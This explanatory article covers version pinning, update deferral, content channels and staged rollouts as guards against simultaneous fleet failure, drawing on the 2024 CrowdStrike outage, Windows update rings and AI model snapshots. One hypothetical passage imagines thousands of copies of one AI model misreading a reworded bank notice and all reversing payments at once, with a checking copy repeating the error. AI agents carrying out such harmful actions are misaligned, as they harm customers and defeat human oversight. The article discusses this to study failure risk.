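# Version pinning and customer-controlled update timing as protection against simultaneous failure

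## What version pinning and update deferral are

Version pinning and update deferral let customers of a software or AI vendor decide when a new version reaches them. A *pin* is a setting that keeps an installation or application on one named version until the customer changes it. A *deferral* is a set delay between a version's release and its installation. Companies use both for operating systems and security software, and developers who build products on AI models use pins so that the model their product relies on does not change.

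Most customers pin versions or defer updates because they want to test a version before they depend on it. Their choice also affects the *fleet*, which is all the running installations of one product across every customer, or all the deployed copies of one AI model. If the whole fleet takes a new version in the same hour, a fault in that version affects all of it in the same hour. If customers adopt the version at different times, part of the fleet is still on the older one when the fault is discovered.

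### How a release reaches customers

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published after one of its updates crashed Windows machines in July 2024, the company first runs automated tests on a new sensor version, then installs it on its own computers, then releases it to early adopters, and finally makes it generally available. Each customer can then set any group of its machines to run the newest generally available version (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2).

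Updates can be staggered in two ways. In vendor staging, the vendor releases a version to a small part of the fleet, watches for trouble and then widens the release. In customer timing, the vendor makes the version available to everyone and each customer decides when to adopt it. Pins, deferrals and N-1 settings are all forms of customer timing.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, it controlled when ChatGPT users got the model. It rolled the model out over time to eligible paid plans and left out free users. Developers reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 as available through the API from the same day, but an application that requested an older version by name kept getting that version.

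Vendor staging protects even customers who never change their update settings, and a vendor can see trouble across the fleet sooner than any single customer can. It doesn't help when the vendor skips stages or moves through them before a fault has time to appear. Customer-controlled timing still helps in that case because it doesn't depend on the vendor's care. However, each customer picks a delay to suit itself, so nobody plans how versions are spread across the fleet. CrowdStrike's list of remedies after July 2024 included both a gradual rollout that starts with a small test group and more customer control over when and where updates arrive.

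### Deferrals, update groups and N-1

Microsoft's *Walkthrough* for Windows administrators gives the date on which a machine is offered an update as the release date plus the deferral. In an example from Microsoft's *Configure Windows Update client policies*, a machine with a 30-day deferral installs a September feature update (a new edition of Windows) in October. Microsoft lets customers defer feature updates for up to 365 days and quality updates, the usually monthly packages of fixes, for up to 30 days.

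An *update group*, which vendors usually call a ring, is a set of machines that receive a release at the same time. In Microsoft's example, a pilot group defers updates by zero days, a fast group by five and a slow group by ten. A quality update released on Tuesday 13 October 2026 would become available to the pilot group that day, to the fast group on the 18th and to the slow group on the 23rd, and each machine would receive it when it next checked for updates. If the update breaks something on the pilot machines on the 14th, the administrator pauses it, and the other two groups wait for the next one.

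However, the delay protects the slow group only if another machine runs the release earlier and someone notices the failure there and acts on it before the ten days are up.

An N-1 setting also keeps a machine behind the newest release, but by one release instead of a set number of days. If the newest sensor is version 7.12, a machine on N-1 runs 7.11, and it moves to 7.12 when 7.13 comes out. Mount Holyoke, an American college that publishes a guide to its Falcon settings, describes an automatically updating N-1 as the default. CrowdStrike updates the normal track about ten times a year, so these machines mostly run a version not much more than 30 days old. They still update at about the same time as each other, but each version they move to has already run on other people's computers for about a month.

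A pin, by contrast, keeps a machine on a fixed version. CrowdStrike's *How to configure Manual Updates* describes a policy that lets the administrator name a specific sensor version or turn version updates off. A machine pinned to 7.11 stays on 7.11 however many newer versions are released.

None of these settings necessarily controls everything that changes a program's behaviour. A *content channel* is a route by which data, rules or settings reach installed software without a new program version. CrowdStrike uses one to deliver Rapid Response Content, files that define which patterns of behaviour its sensor should look for, without changing the sensor's version number. CrowdStrike (2024) compares these "channel files" to instruction manuals for the sensor. The company sent out the faulty update of July 2024 by this route.

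### Snapshots and aliases

A customer of an AI company usually installs nothing. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's application names a model in each request. The customer pins a version through that name.

A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a model with its own, often dated, identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that it performs and behaves consistently. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved sora-2, an alias for its video model, to a snapshot dated 8 December 2025. From then on, applications that requested sora-2 got a different model with no change to their own code. Customers who wanted the earlier model had to request sora-2-2025-10-06.

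A model name without a date can be either a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Customers have to check the provider's documentation to know whether the name they use is pinned.

### Common-cause failure

When a whole fleet breaks at once, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance as typical causes. In software, the shared cause can be the code itself, since every installation of a version contains the same mistakes.

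If 1,000 machines each fail on 1% of days, their failures may be independent, meaning that one machine's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail, or they may all fail on the same days.

| | Independent failures | Failures all together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| A normal day | 4 to 16 failures, on about 96 days in 100 | No failures, on 99 days in 100 |
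| More than 25 failures | Less than once in a century | One day in 100 |
| All 1,000 down | 1 chance in 10 to the power of 2,000 | One day in 100 |

If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 machines a day, whether they fail independently or all together. When failures are independent, a company with a few technicians and 25 spare computers can get through practically any day. When all the machines fail together, the company loses none on most days, but on an average of one day in 100 it loses all 1,000, plus the spares if they run the same software.

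Common-cause failure worries people who build safety systems because those systems rely on backups. If two pumps are each out 1% of the time and fail independently, both are out 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. If one cause always stops both, they are both out 1% of the time, and the second pump adds no protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at nuclear plants, because they can defeat the redundancy in the design.

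The trigger for a simultaneous failure can come after the release. NRC's *Item C-13* began as a concern about identical components failing together under identical or nearly identical conditions. Software can fail the same way because of a *latent fault*, which goes unnoticed in a version until a later input triggers it. Deferral works best against faults that appear soon after installation. A latent fault can go undetected in the pilot, fast and slow groups, and all three may be running the faulty version by the time the input arrives.

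### The concern about AI models

With AI models, the identical components are copies of one model used by many organisations. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gave an early formal treatment of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term draws a comparison with farming, where a single crop is exposed to a single blight. The paper shows that, even without a sudden failure, the overall quality of decisions can fall when employers or lenders all adopt one algorithm, although that algorithm may be more accurate for each of them alone. The same people can also be harmed repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that trying another place protects an applicant far less when the errors of different places are correlated.

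Pinning is aimed more at faults in widely shared models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, which creates single points of failure because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends this to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Few companies can afford to make frontier models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their failure modes and security weaknesses.

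Suppose several thousand companies let copies of one model handle their payments. A large bank rewords a standard notice, and the model misreads the new wording as an instruction to reverse recent transfers. The copies all read the notice the same morning, and every one of them may make the same mistake. If human clerks handled the payments, some would misread the notice too, but others would find it odd and call the bank. A second copy of the model assigned to check the first one's work may well make the same mistake.

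The copies in this story act alike because they are the same model and met the same trigger. They haven't communicated, and none is trying to gain power. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that deliberately seek power, but thousands of agents without that aim could also do great damage by taking the same harmful action at once. In one respect, they are harder to deal with than crashed computers, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on with it, while a crashed computer stops.

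### What a pin would have to do

Pinning is meant to prevent customers on different snapshots from all failing together. If a new snapshot is worse in some dangerous way, it harms only the customers who have adopted it, and the rest have time to hear of the problem. If a trigger sets off a latent fault in one snapshot, applications on another keep working, provided that the other doesn't have the same fault. The drawback is that customers who delay an update also delay getting its improvements and repairs. The protection also depends on customers choosing different snapshots. If they all pin the same one, they are safe from unexpected changes, but the fleet is still a monoculture in which one fault can affect everyone.

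Whether customers who do choose differently get this protection depends on the answers to three questions.

A version pin may leave another route open for changes, as with Falcon's content channel. On Windows, Microsoft lets administrators hold back new feature versions while security and quality updates continue to install. A model snapshot has a similar gap. Anthropic keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, fixed for each identifier, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. These are part of the *serving stack*, which consists of the hardware, inference code, routing, filters and hidden instructions between a model's weights and the customer.

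Different versions may still fail together, because a new version often keeps much of the old one. A *shared fault*, one present in every version in use, will affect all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so there is little reason to assume that two snapshots from one provider fail independently.

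A customer can keep a version pinned only until the vendor takes it out of service, on a date the vendor chooses. The announcement is called the version's *deprecation*, and the day it stops working is its *retirement*. OpenAI released gpt-5-2025-08-07 in August 2025 and gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would shut the snapshot down on 11 December, sixteen months after release. The same date applies to every customer still pinned to it.

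## Finding every channel that can change the software

Before a company decides how long to delay updates, it needs to know which changes its settings can delay. For each product, an administrator should list every channel through which the vendor can change how the software behaves, then check which ones the version setting controls.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the Falcon sensor but not its channel files. CrowdStrike updated channel files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Three updates a day would be more than 1,000 changes a year, compared with about ten new sensor versions. A customer who tested every sensor version before installing it still checked only a small fraction of the changes that reached its machines.

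### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The outage began with a mistake in sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released on 28 February 2024. This version added detection of attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Code inside the sensor collected information about each pipe, and channel file 291 contained the patterns to compare it with.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the detector's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

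The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read a value there. CrowdStrike's automated tests missed the mistake because they used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The detector passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released the first pattern to customers that day. It released three more in April, and they all worked.

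At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of file 291 to all its customers without a staged rollout. The new version added two patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that checked each file before release, had found nothing wrong because it relied on the definition with 21 fields. CrowdStrike trusted that result, the March stress test and the success of the earlier patterns.

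The next time a program created a named pipe on one of these machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory just past the end of the list and used it as the address of a piece of text, but the address was invalid. This kind of error usually crashes only the program it occurs in, but this part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows.

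CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. The outage could affect any Windows machine that ran sensor 7.11 or later, was online during those 78 minutes and received the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected. Macs and Linux machines don't use file 291 and kept working.

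Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so many of them crashed again before they could download the corrected file. In its *Tech Alert* (2024), CrowdStrike told administrators to restart these machines in Safe Mode, a limited form of Windows, and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might first need its recovery key. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

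### Why N-1 and N-2 didn't help

In July 2024, customers could already choose between N, N-1 and N-2, but their choice applied only to the sensor. Machines on all three settings received the new file 291 in the same 78 minutes.

Release dates give a good idea of which versions those machines were running. Macnica (2025), which distributes Falcon in Japan, dates version 7.25 to 16 May 2025, so CrowdStrike released 14 versions in the 443 days after 7.11, or about one every 32 days. At that pace, it would have released four more versions by 19 July 2024, 142 days after 7.11, which makes N about 7.15, N-1 about 7.14 and N-2 about 7.13.

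These version numbers are estimates, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact pace of releases. At ten releases a year, N-2 would have been 7.12, which also contained the mistake. A machine on N-2 would have been safe only if CrowdStrike had released at most one new version in the almost five months after 7.11.

CrowdStrike's *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024) mentions machines with sensor version 7.10 or earlier, which needed no repair. These sensors predated the named-pipe detector, so they did not use the patterns in file 291.

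Some of these machines may have been on a long-term-support version, which CrowdStrike maintains for customers who can't install a new sensor every month. According to Mount Holyoke College, long-term versions come out each June and December and have 12 months of support. If CrowdStrike followed that schedule in 2023, the December version was older than 7.11 and still supported on the day of the outage. A supported sensor without the mistake therefore probably existed, but CrowdStrike's notice about the 7.10 machines doesn't say that they ran a long-term version.

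Staying on such an old sensor would have prevented the crash only by luck. The customer would have gone without the named-pipe detector since February, and the next bad channel file might have involved a feature the old sensor had.

The outage required both a fault in the sensor and a file that exposed it, and the two reached machines by different routes. The fault came with a sensor version, so a customer's N-1 or N-2 setting delayed it, but by July every machine on these settings had the faulty code. A customer could have tested sensor version 7.11 for a month and found nothing, because the pattern that caused the crash didn't exist yet.

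Outside certification left the same gap. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor to Microsoft's hardware certification program, which tests it with the channel files current at the time. Channel files released later the same week reach customers without going through those tests.

### Delta's claim that it had refused automatic updates

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming that the faulty file had reached its computers even though the airline had turned off automatic updates. CrowdStrike responded that Delta's claims relied on misinformation and showed a poor understanding of how modern security software works. It also blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated computer systems.

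Delta may well have turned off every update setting it could find. Five days after the outage, CrowdStrike wrote that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor". That is consistent with Delta's account, because the sensor setting didn't cover channel files. An administrator who had turned off sensor updates could easily believe that Delta had refused all updates, and CrowdStrike could still say that it had never changed Delta's sensor version.

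The two companies also disagree about who is responsible for the damage. According to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), Delta canceled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. United Airlines canceled about 1,500 flights. The comparison partly supports CrowdStrike's point about Delta's recovery, since both airlines faced the same outage, but it doesn't help settle whether CrowdStrike had permission to send the file.

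Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its case against CrowdStrike in May 2025. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both cases were still pending in June 2026. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed a separate lawsuit by shareholders who accused CrowdStrike of hiding poor testing, because they hadn't made a strong enough case that the company intended to defraud them. His decision didn't settle whether the testing was adequate, and he allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint.

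To avoid this kind of dispute, a company can ask what the vendor can still change after the company turns off automatic updates.

### The controls CrowdStrike has added

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had introduced the staged content releases and customer controls it had promised after the outage. After each stage, it now checks how the new content affects machines before widening the release. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further controls, including separate schedules for different groups of machines and *content pinning*, which keeps a machine on one version of the content.

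These controls are separate from the sensor setting. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a guide to managing them through code, divides content into four categories:

- sensor operations
- system-critical content
- vulnerability management
- rapid response, which in this guide means lists of what to allow or block

For each category, the customer chooses early access or general release. On general release, the customer can delay updates by 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours. A company can put its test machines on early access and delay updates to its most important servers by the full 72 hours.

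Customers can pause updates indefinitely in three of the categories, but they can delay system-critical content by at most 72 hours. The guide also has a field for pinning system-critical content to a specific version, which stops automatic updates and so seems to get around the ban on pausing. In the guide's example of a policy with pins, the other three categories are pinned and system-critical content has only a 24-hour delay. A customer who wants to rely on a pin for system-critical content should test it on a spare machine and ask CrowdStrike whether the company can override the pin in an emergency.

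The category names can also mislead. CrowdStrike called the faulty file of July 2024, Channel File 291, "Rapid Response Content", but the rapid response category in the new controls covers allow and block lists. CrowdStrike doesn't say in the guide which category would now include a file like 291. A customer who delays only the rapid response category may therefore have no protection from a repeat of the outage.

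Administrators should check the default policy too, because it covers machines that have no content policy of their own. A company might delay content by 48 hours on its main servers but forget to set a policy for a new group of laptops. Those laptops then follow the default policy, which may have no delay.

The new settings would have given customers a chance to avoid the 2024 crash, since CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes. They don't protect a customer who leaves every delay at zero, though CrowdStrike's own staging may catch the problem first.

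### How Microsoft Defender handles the same problem

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software that comes with Windows, has three update routes. Microsoft updates the program and its scanning engine about once a month, and releases definitions, which describe known malware, several times a day.

Administrators have the most control over the monthly program and engine updates. They can get these updates in a preview, join Microsoft's gradual rollout early or late, or add a 48-hour delay. For definitions, the rollout setting offers only a "staged" channel and a "broad" channel. Both follow Microsoft's rollout, and neither lets the customer set a delay in hours.

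The Windows update deferral doesn't apply to Defender's definitions, so a machine that defers quality updates by 30 days can still receive definitions that Microsoft released this morning. To delay definitions by a fixed period, a company has to distribute them from its own server and decide when to put each new set there.

CrowdStrike therefore gives customers more direct control over the timing of content updates than Defender does. In both products, delaying these updates can leave computers exposed to new attacks, because the software relies on updated definitions and detection patterns to recognize them.

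### Other failures outside the version setting

The CrowdStrike outage had a close precedent. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a definition file, number 5958, that wrongly flagged svchost.exe as a virus. Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file, and many of the machines lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

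McAfee replaced the definitions the same day, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the replacement, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. McAfee hadn't released a new version of its antivirus program, so a company that stayed on an older version would still have been at risk if it took the daily definitions. Companies with several versions of Windows were better off, because the damage was largely limited to one version.

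A vendor can also change software without sending new code or definitions. Google builds unfinished features into its Chrome browser and later switches them on remotely for some or all users. In November 2019, it switched on a feature that saved power by not drawing windows hidden behind others. Many companies run Chrome on shared servers that employees connect to from their desks. There, Chrome wrongly treated visible windows as hidden, and employees saw blank white pages.

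Google had tested the feature in the beta version of Chrome for about five months, then turned it on for about 1% of Chrome 77 and 78 users for a month without any reports of trouble. When it extended the feature to everyone else on those versions, the problem appeared across many companies at once. Google switched the feature off two days later.

This failure shows that running different versions may not protect customers. Chrome 77 and 78 both contained the feature, and Google's remote switch worked on both, so a company that had stayed one version behind still got the blank pages. The 1% trial didn't protect companies either, presumably because too few users in it worked on shared servers. Google has since added a setting that lets administrators turn off these remote experiments or limit them to critical fixes.

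Customers of a cloud service may have no version to choose. Every request to Google Cloud passes through a system called Service Control, which checks that the request has permission and is within the customer's usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added new code to this system and rolled it out region by region. The code would crash if it read a policy with certain fields left blank. No such policy existed during the rollout, so the new code never ran and the staged rollout didn't expose the bug.

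On 12 June, Google added a policy with blank fields to its database. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Google's engineers turned off the new code within about 40 minutes, but its large Iowa region took almost three hours to recover. Customers who had spread their work across several regions to protect against a local failure lost service in all of them.

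Google and CrowdStrike both released their code in stages but sent the data that triggered the fault to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's customers could at least have kept a machine on an older sensor version. Google Cloud's customers couldn't refuse either the code or the policy data, so their only protection was a backup that didn't depend on Google Cloud.

### Making the inventory

An administrator can begin by pinning a product to one version on a test machine and recording what still changes over the next two weeks. With Falcon, this test would have revealed the channel files before July 2024. These files sit in a folder on each machine, and their names begin with "C-". Their timestamps would have changed while the sensor version stayed the same.

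This test will miss some changes, because a remote switch like the one in Chrome can leave the program files untouched, and a change to a cloud service happens on the vendor's computers. The administrator also needs to ask the vendor what it can change without a new version number, whether it releases those changes in stages, and whether customers can delay or refuse them. Asking about emergencies separately helps, because a vendor may keep the right to override a customer's settings when it considers a fix urgent.

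Blocking a route completely can cause problems. According to CrowdStrike's glossary, Falcon's channel files also carry the customer's settings, including its allow and block lists. If a company blocked all channel files at its firewall, its own changes to those settings would also stop reaching its machines.

The same glossary entry points to an easily forgotten route, the company's own administrators. A mistaken entry in a block list can stop a program on every machine that uses the list. The vendor's staged rollout doesn't protect against this, so the company should try its own changes on a few machines first.

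Once the list is complete, the administrator should test each control. For example, a machine set to delay content by 24 hours should receive new content a day later than a machine with no delay. CrowdStrike's customers can check this easily because they can see when each machine last received an update. The test is worth repeating after the vendor reorganises its settings, since a new category may start without a delay.

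The table below is a starting point. The administrator fills in one copy for each product and adds a row for any route that isn't listed.

| Route | What it can change | Does the version setting control it? | Other controls to look for | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program version | The program's code | Yes | N-1, deferral or pin | The version and delay for each update group |
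| Detection content or definitions | What the program detects and blocks | Usually not | Falcon: delay of up to 72 hours, or a content pin. Defender: staged or broad rollout | The delay for each category, and any category that the customer can't pause |
| The customer's own settings | Exclusions, allow lists and block lists | No | The company's own approval process and test group | Who can make changes, and how many machines each change reaches at once |
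| Remote switches and experiments | Features already present in the program | No | Chrome: a setting that turns experiments off or limits them to critical fixes | Which machines still take part |
| The vendor's cloud service | Permissions, usage limits and anything else the vendor runs | No | Often none | What stops working if the service fails, and what the company will use instead |
| Software around a hosted AI model | Filters, routing and hidden instructions | No | Depends on the provider | Which changes the provider announces, and how the company will notice the others |

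## Choosing how long to wait and which machines go first

For every channel on the list that allows a delay, the administrator has to choose a number of hours or days. A delay protects a machine only if the fault shows itself on someone else's machines, someone reports it, and someone stops the release, all before the delay runs out. Measured from the moment of release:

*time until the fault appears + time until someone reports it + time until someone stops the release < delay*

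The vendor can withdraw a faulty update for everyone, or the customer's administrator can pause it for the machines that are still waiting. If neither does, those machines install it on schedule. A company that defers updates by ten days but never checks its test machines or the vendor's notices depends on the vendor to withdraw a faulty update within that time.

### Delays that would have worked in July 2024

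CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty channel file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. With the delays that Falcon offers now, the file would have been due as follows:

| Content delay | File due at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 04:09 | The machine can receive the file for 78 minutes |
| 1 hour | 05:09 | The machine can receive the file for 18 minutes |
| 2 hours | 06:09 | CrowdStrike withdrew the file 42 minutes earlier |

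With a one-hour delay, a machine that stayed online would probably still have crashed, an hour later. A two-hour delay would have prevented the crash, assuming that many other customers still took the file at 04:09 and CrowdStrike saw their machines crash as early as it did.

Two hours is too short as a general rule because other vendors have taken longer to react. McAfee replaced its faulty April 2010 definitions later the same day, and Google took two days to switch off the Chrome feature that produced blank pages. Falcon's longest delay, 72 hours, would have covered faults that lasted as long as either of these.

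Staying one or two releases behind on the sensor would not have avoided the flaw in version 7.11, which lay latent for almost five months. An N-1 setting delays a version by roughly one month and an N-2 setting by roughly two. To still be on 7.10 in July, a customer would have had to stay about five releases behind, with no sign during those months that it was worth doing.

A lag can also delay a fix. CrowdStrike avoided this by adding the fix to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onward, and planned to make the fixed versions generally available by 9 August 2024. A customer on N-2 could get the fix without moving to the newest sensor. Before choosing a long lag, an administrator should ask whether the vendor also fixes older versions.

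### Windows deferrals, pauses and deadlines

Windows lets customers defer quality updates for up to 30 days and feature updates for up to 365 days. Microsoft also lists a class of updates that customers can't defer.

An administrator who finds a problem can pause updates for up to 35 days from a chosen start date. When the pause expires, the machine checks for updates again, and the administrator can then start another pause. According to Microsoft's guide, the pause box in the local policy editor stays ticked after the pause expires, so an administrator who relies on it may believe that updates are still paused.

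A pause usually gives Microsoft time to fix a faulty update. Quality updates normally come out on the second Tuesday of each month, so they are 28 or 35 days apart. If an administrator pauses the October 2026 update on the 14th, the pause lasts until 18 November, by which time the November update, due on the 10th, should be out. Microsoft expects paused machines to move on to the next update, "which ideally won't have the same issue".

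The deferral sets the earliest day a machine can get an update. The latest day depends on the *deadline*, which is how many days a user can put off the installation, and on a grace period before the machine restarts by itself. In Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, the deadline can be 2 to 30 days and the grace period 0 to 7, according to Microsoft's *Update rings policy settings*.

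The deferral period starts when Microsoft releases the update, but the deadline period starts when the machine first finds it. With a ten-day deferral, a two-day deadline and a two-day grace period, a machine in daily use should restart into the new version by about 14 days after release. A laptop that is switched off for the first 20 days has until about day 24.

Test machines need short deadlines and people who use them every day. If a test machine installs a faulty update on day six, its failure comes too late to protect a group that gets the update on day four. Late installation does no harm on the machines scheduled to update last.

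An administrator can keep a machine on one version of Windows by naming it as the target version. Deferrals of feature updates then stop applying. If nobody changes the target before support for that version ends, Windows updates the machine automatically 60 days later.

### An example with five groups

Microsoft's *Windows Update for Business Rings* sets out five update groups with the deferrals shown below. It doesn't give their sizes, so the shares in the table are an assumption for a company with 10,000 machines.

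| Group | Quality deferral | Feature deferral | Share of machines | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 days | 0 days | 1% | 100 machines (1%) |
| Pilot | 2 days | 10 days | 9% | 1,000 machines (10%) |
| Fast | 4 days | 30 days | 20% | 3,000 machines (30%) |
| Broad | 7 days | 60 days | 50% | 8,000 machines (80%) |
| Critical | 10 days | 90 days | 20% | 10,000 machines (100%) |

Suppose every machine installs a quality update on the day it becomes available to its group. If the administrator halts a faulty update on day 3, it has reached the test and pilot groups, or 10% of the machines. If the administrator halts it on day 8, it has also reached the broad group, bringing the total to 80%.

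Most of the damage comes between day 6 and day 7. Halting the rollout on day 6 leaves 3,000 machines with the faulty update, while halting it on day 7 can leave 8,000. The administrator could reduce that jump by splitting the broad group in half and deferring the second half's updates by nine days. If the rollout were then halted on day 8, the faulty update would have reached 55% of the machines. The last group would still get its updates on day 10.

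Whether ten days is long enough depends on how quickly people find faults in Windows updates. Microsoft's *Resolved issues*, a list of repaired faults for Windows Server 2025, offers some evidence. For 12 faults between February 2025 and April 2026, it gives the release date of the update that caused the fault and the date Microsoft opened its notice. The table applies the five groups to those dates, assuming the administrator pauses updates on the day the notice opens.

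| Days from release to notice | Number of faults | Share of machines reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 or 3 | 6 | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 80% |
| 22, 28, 35 and 42 | 4 | 100% |

The groups would have worked well for seven of the 12 faults. In four cases, every machine would have had the update well before Microsoft described the problem. A company that deferred updates on its most important machines by the full 30 days would have learned of ten of the 12 faults before installing the updates that caused them, but those machines would also have gone a month without each security fix.

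Twelve faults are a small sample, and Microsoft later concluded that one of them affected Windows 11 and not the server edition. An administrator may also hear of a problem before Microsoft's notice, from the test group or from other companies. Still, eight of the notices came within a week and the other four only after 22 days or more, which suggests two kinds of fault. Some cause obvious trouble within days, and a modest delay protects against them. Others stay hidden for weeks because few machines meet the conditions that expose them.

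Customers can uninstall a feature update only for a limited time, which is 30 days in Microsoft's example. The test machines install the update on day 0 and can't uninstall it after day 30, around the time the fast group gets it. If someone finds a fault on day 45, the fast group can still go back to the old version, but the test and pilot groups can't. Intune allows up to 60 days, and a company that leaves long gaps between groups has good reason to set a longer period than 30 days.

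### Which machines should go first

A first group made up only of spare computers or the IT department's laptops is easy to repair, but it may miss a fault because those machines may not run the software or do the work that exposes it.

Microsoft's update of 14 April 2026 made some domain controllers restart repeatedly. These servers check logins for an organisation's network, so people could have lost access to everything on it. The fault affected only domain controllers in networks that had several linked domains and used Privileged Access Management, a feature that restricts administrator accounts. A test group of 100 or even 1,000 laptops would have run the same update without trouble.

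Other faults on Microsoft's list also appeared only in particular setups. One affected a keyboard tool for Traditional Chinese. Another stopped Windows from fully synchronising user groups with more than 10,000 members, which a small test network would not contain.

A randomly chosen first group can miss a rare kind of machine. In a company with 10,000 machines, of which 20 are domain controllers, a random group of 100 would include no domain controller about 82% of the time. The administrator should instead list the different kinds of machine the company depends on and put at least one of each in the first group. The list should cover differences in language, hardware, security settings and important programs, as well as between servers and desktops.

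The size of the first group also matters, because some faults strike only a fraction of susceptible machines. If a fault strikes one susceptible machine in 100, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it in a group of *n* such machines is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for a group of 100, but under 10% if the fault strikes only one machine in 1,000. Later groups therefore have to act as test groups too, and the gaps between them need to be long enough for someone to notice a fault.

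Putting an important server in the test group is risky, but companies usually have more than one server doing the same job. A company with two domain controllers can update one in the test group and leave the other until day 10. If the update breaks the first, the second can keep logins working. If both were in the critical group, the company would lose the early warning, and an update that broke one would probably break the other at the same time.

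A company can gain more time to find faults by testing updates before their general release. Microsoft gives customers access to preview versions of Windows. For feature updates, Microsoft recommends installing the preview in the IT department on the day it appears and passing it to a wider group of testers 7 to 10 days later.

### The best day to install a security patch

An update that repairs a security flaw leaves a machine open to attack until it arrives. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to calculate when the benefit of waiting runs out. As time passes and other people use a patch without trouble, it becomes less likely that the patch is faulty. Meanwhile, attackers learn about the flaw, and the risk of a break-in grows. In their model, the administrator should install the patch on the first day *t* when:

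*p_fail(t) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing it ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of recovering from a break-in*

Here, *p_fail(t)* is the probability that a patch which still looks sound on day *t* will turn out to be faulty. The other probability, *p_breach(t)*, is the chance of a break-in if the machine is still unpatched on that day. If installation costs almost nothing, and cleaning up after a break-in costs *C* times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule becomes:

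*p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)*

To estimate the first probability, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch. Vendors later revised or withdrew the patches for 20 of the other 112 entries, or 18%. They took a median of 17.5 days to announce a problem with a patch, and the slowest announcement took 500 days.

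On the day of release, a patch has roughly an 18% chance (20 in 112) of being faulty. After 17.5 days, ten of the faulty patches have been identified, and 10 of the remaining 102 are faulty, or about 10%. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, the rule recommends installing immediately if the chance of a break-in is above about 1.8%. By day 18, it recommends installing if the chance is above about 1%.

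The administrator has to estimate the chance of a break-in, because it differs so much between machines. A private server behind a firewall is in less danger than a public website that hosts controversial political material. Beattie and colleagues had no general figure for this chance, so they looked at how the discovery of faulty patches slowed over time. The curve had two bends, at 10 and 30 days, and they recommended installing patches at one of those points.

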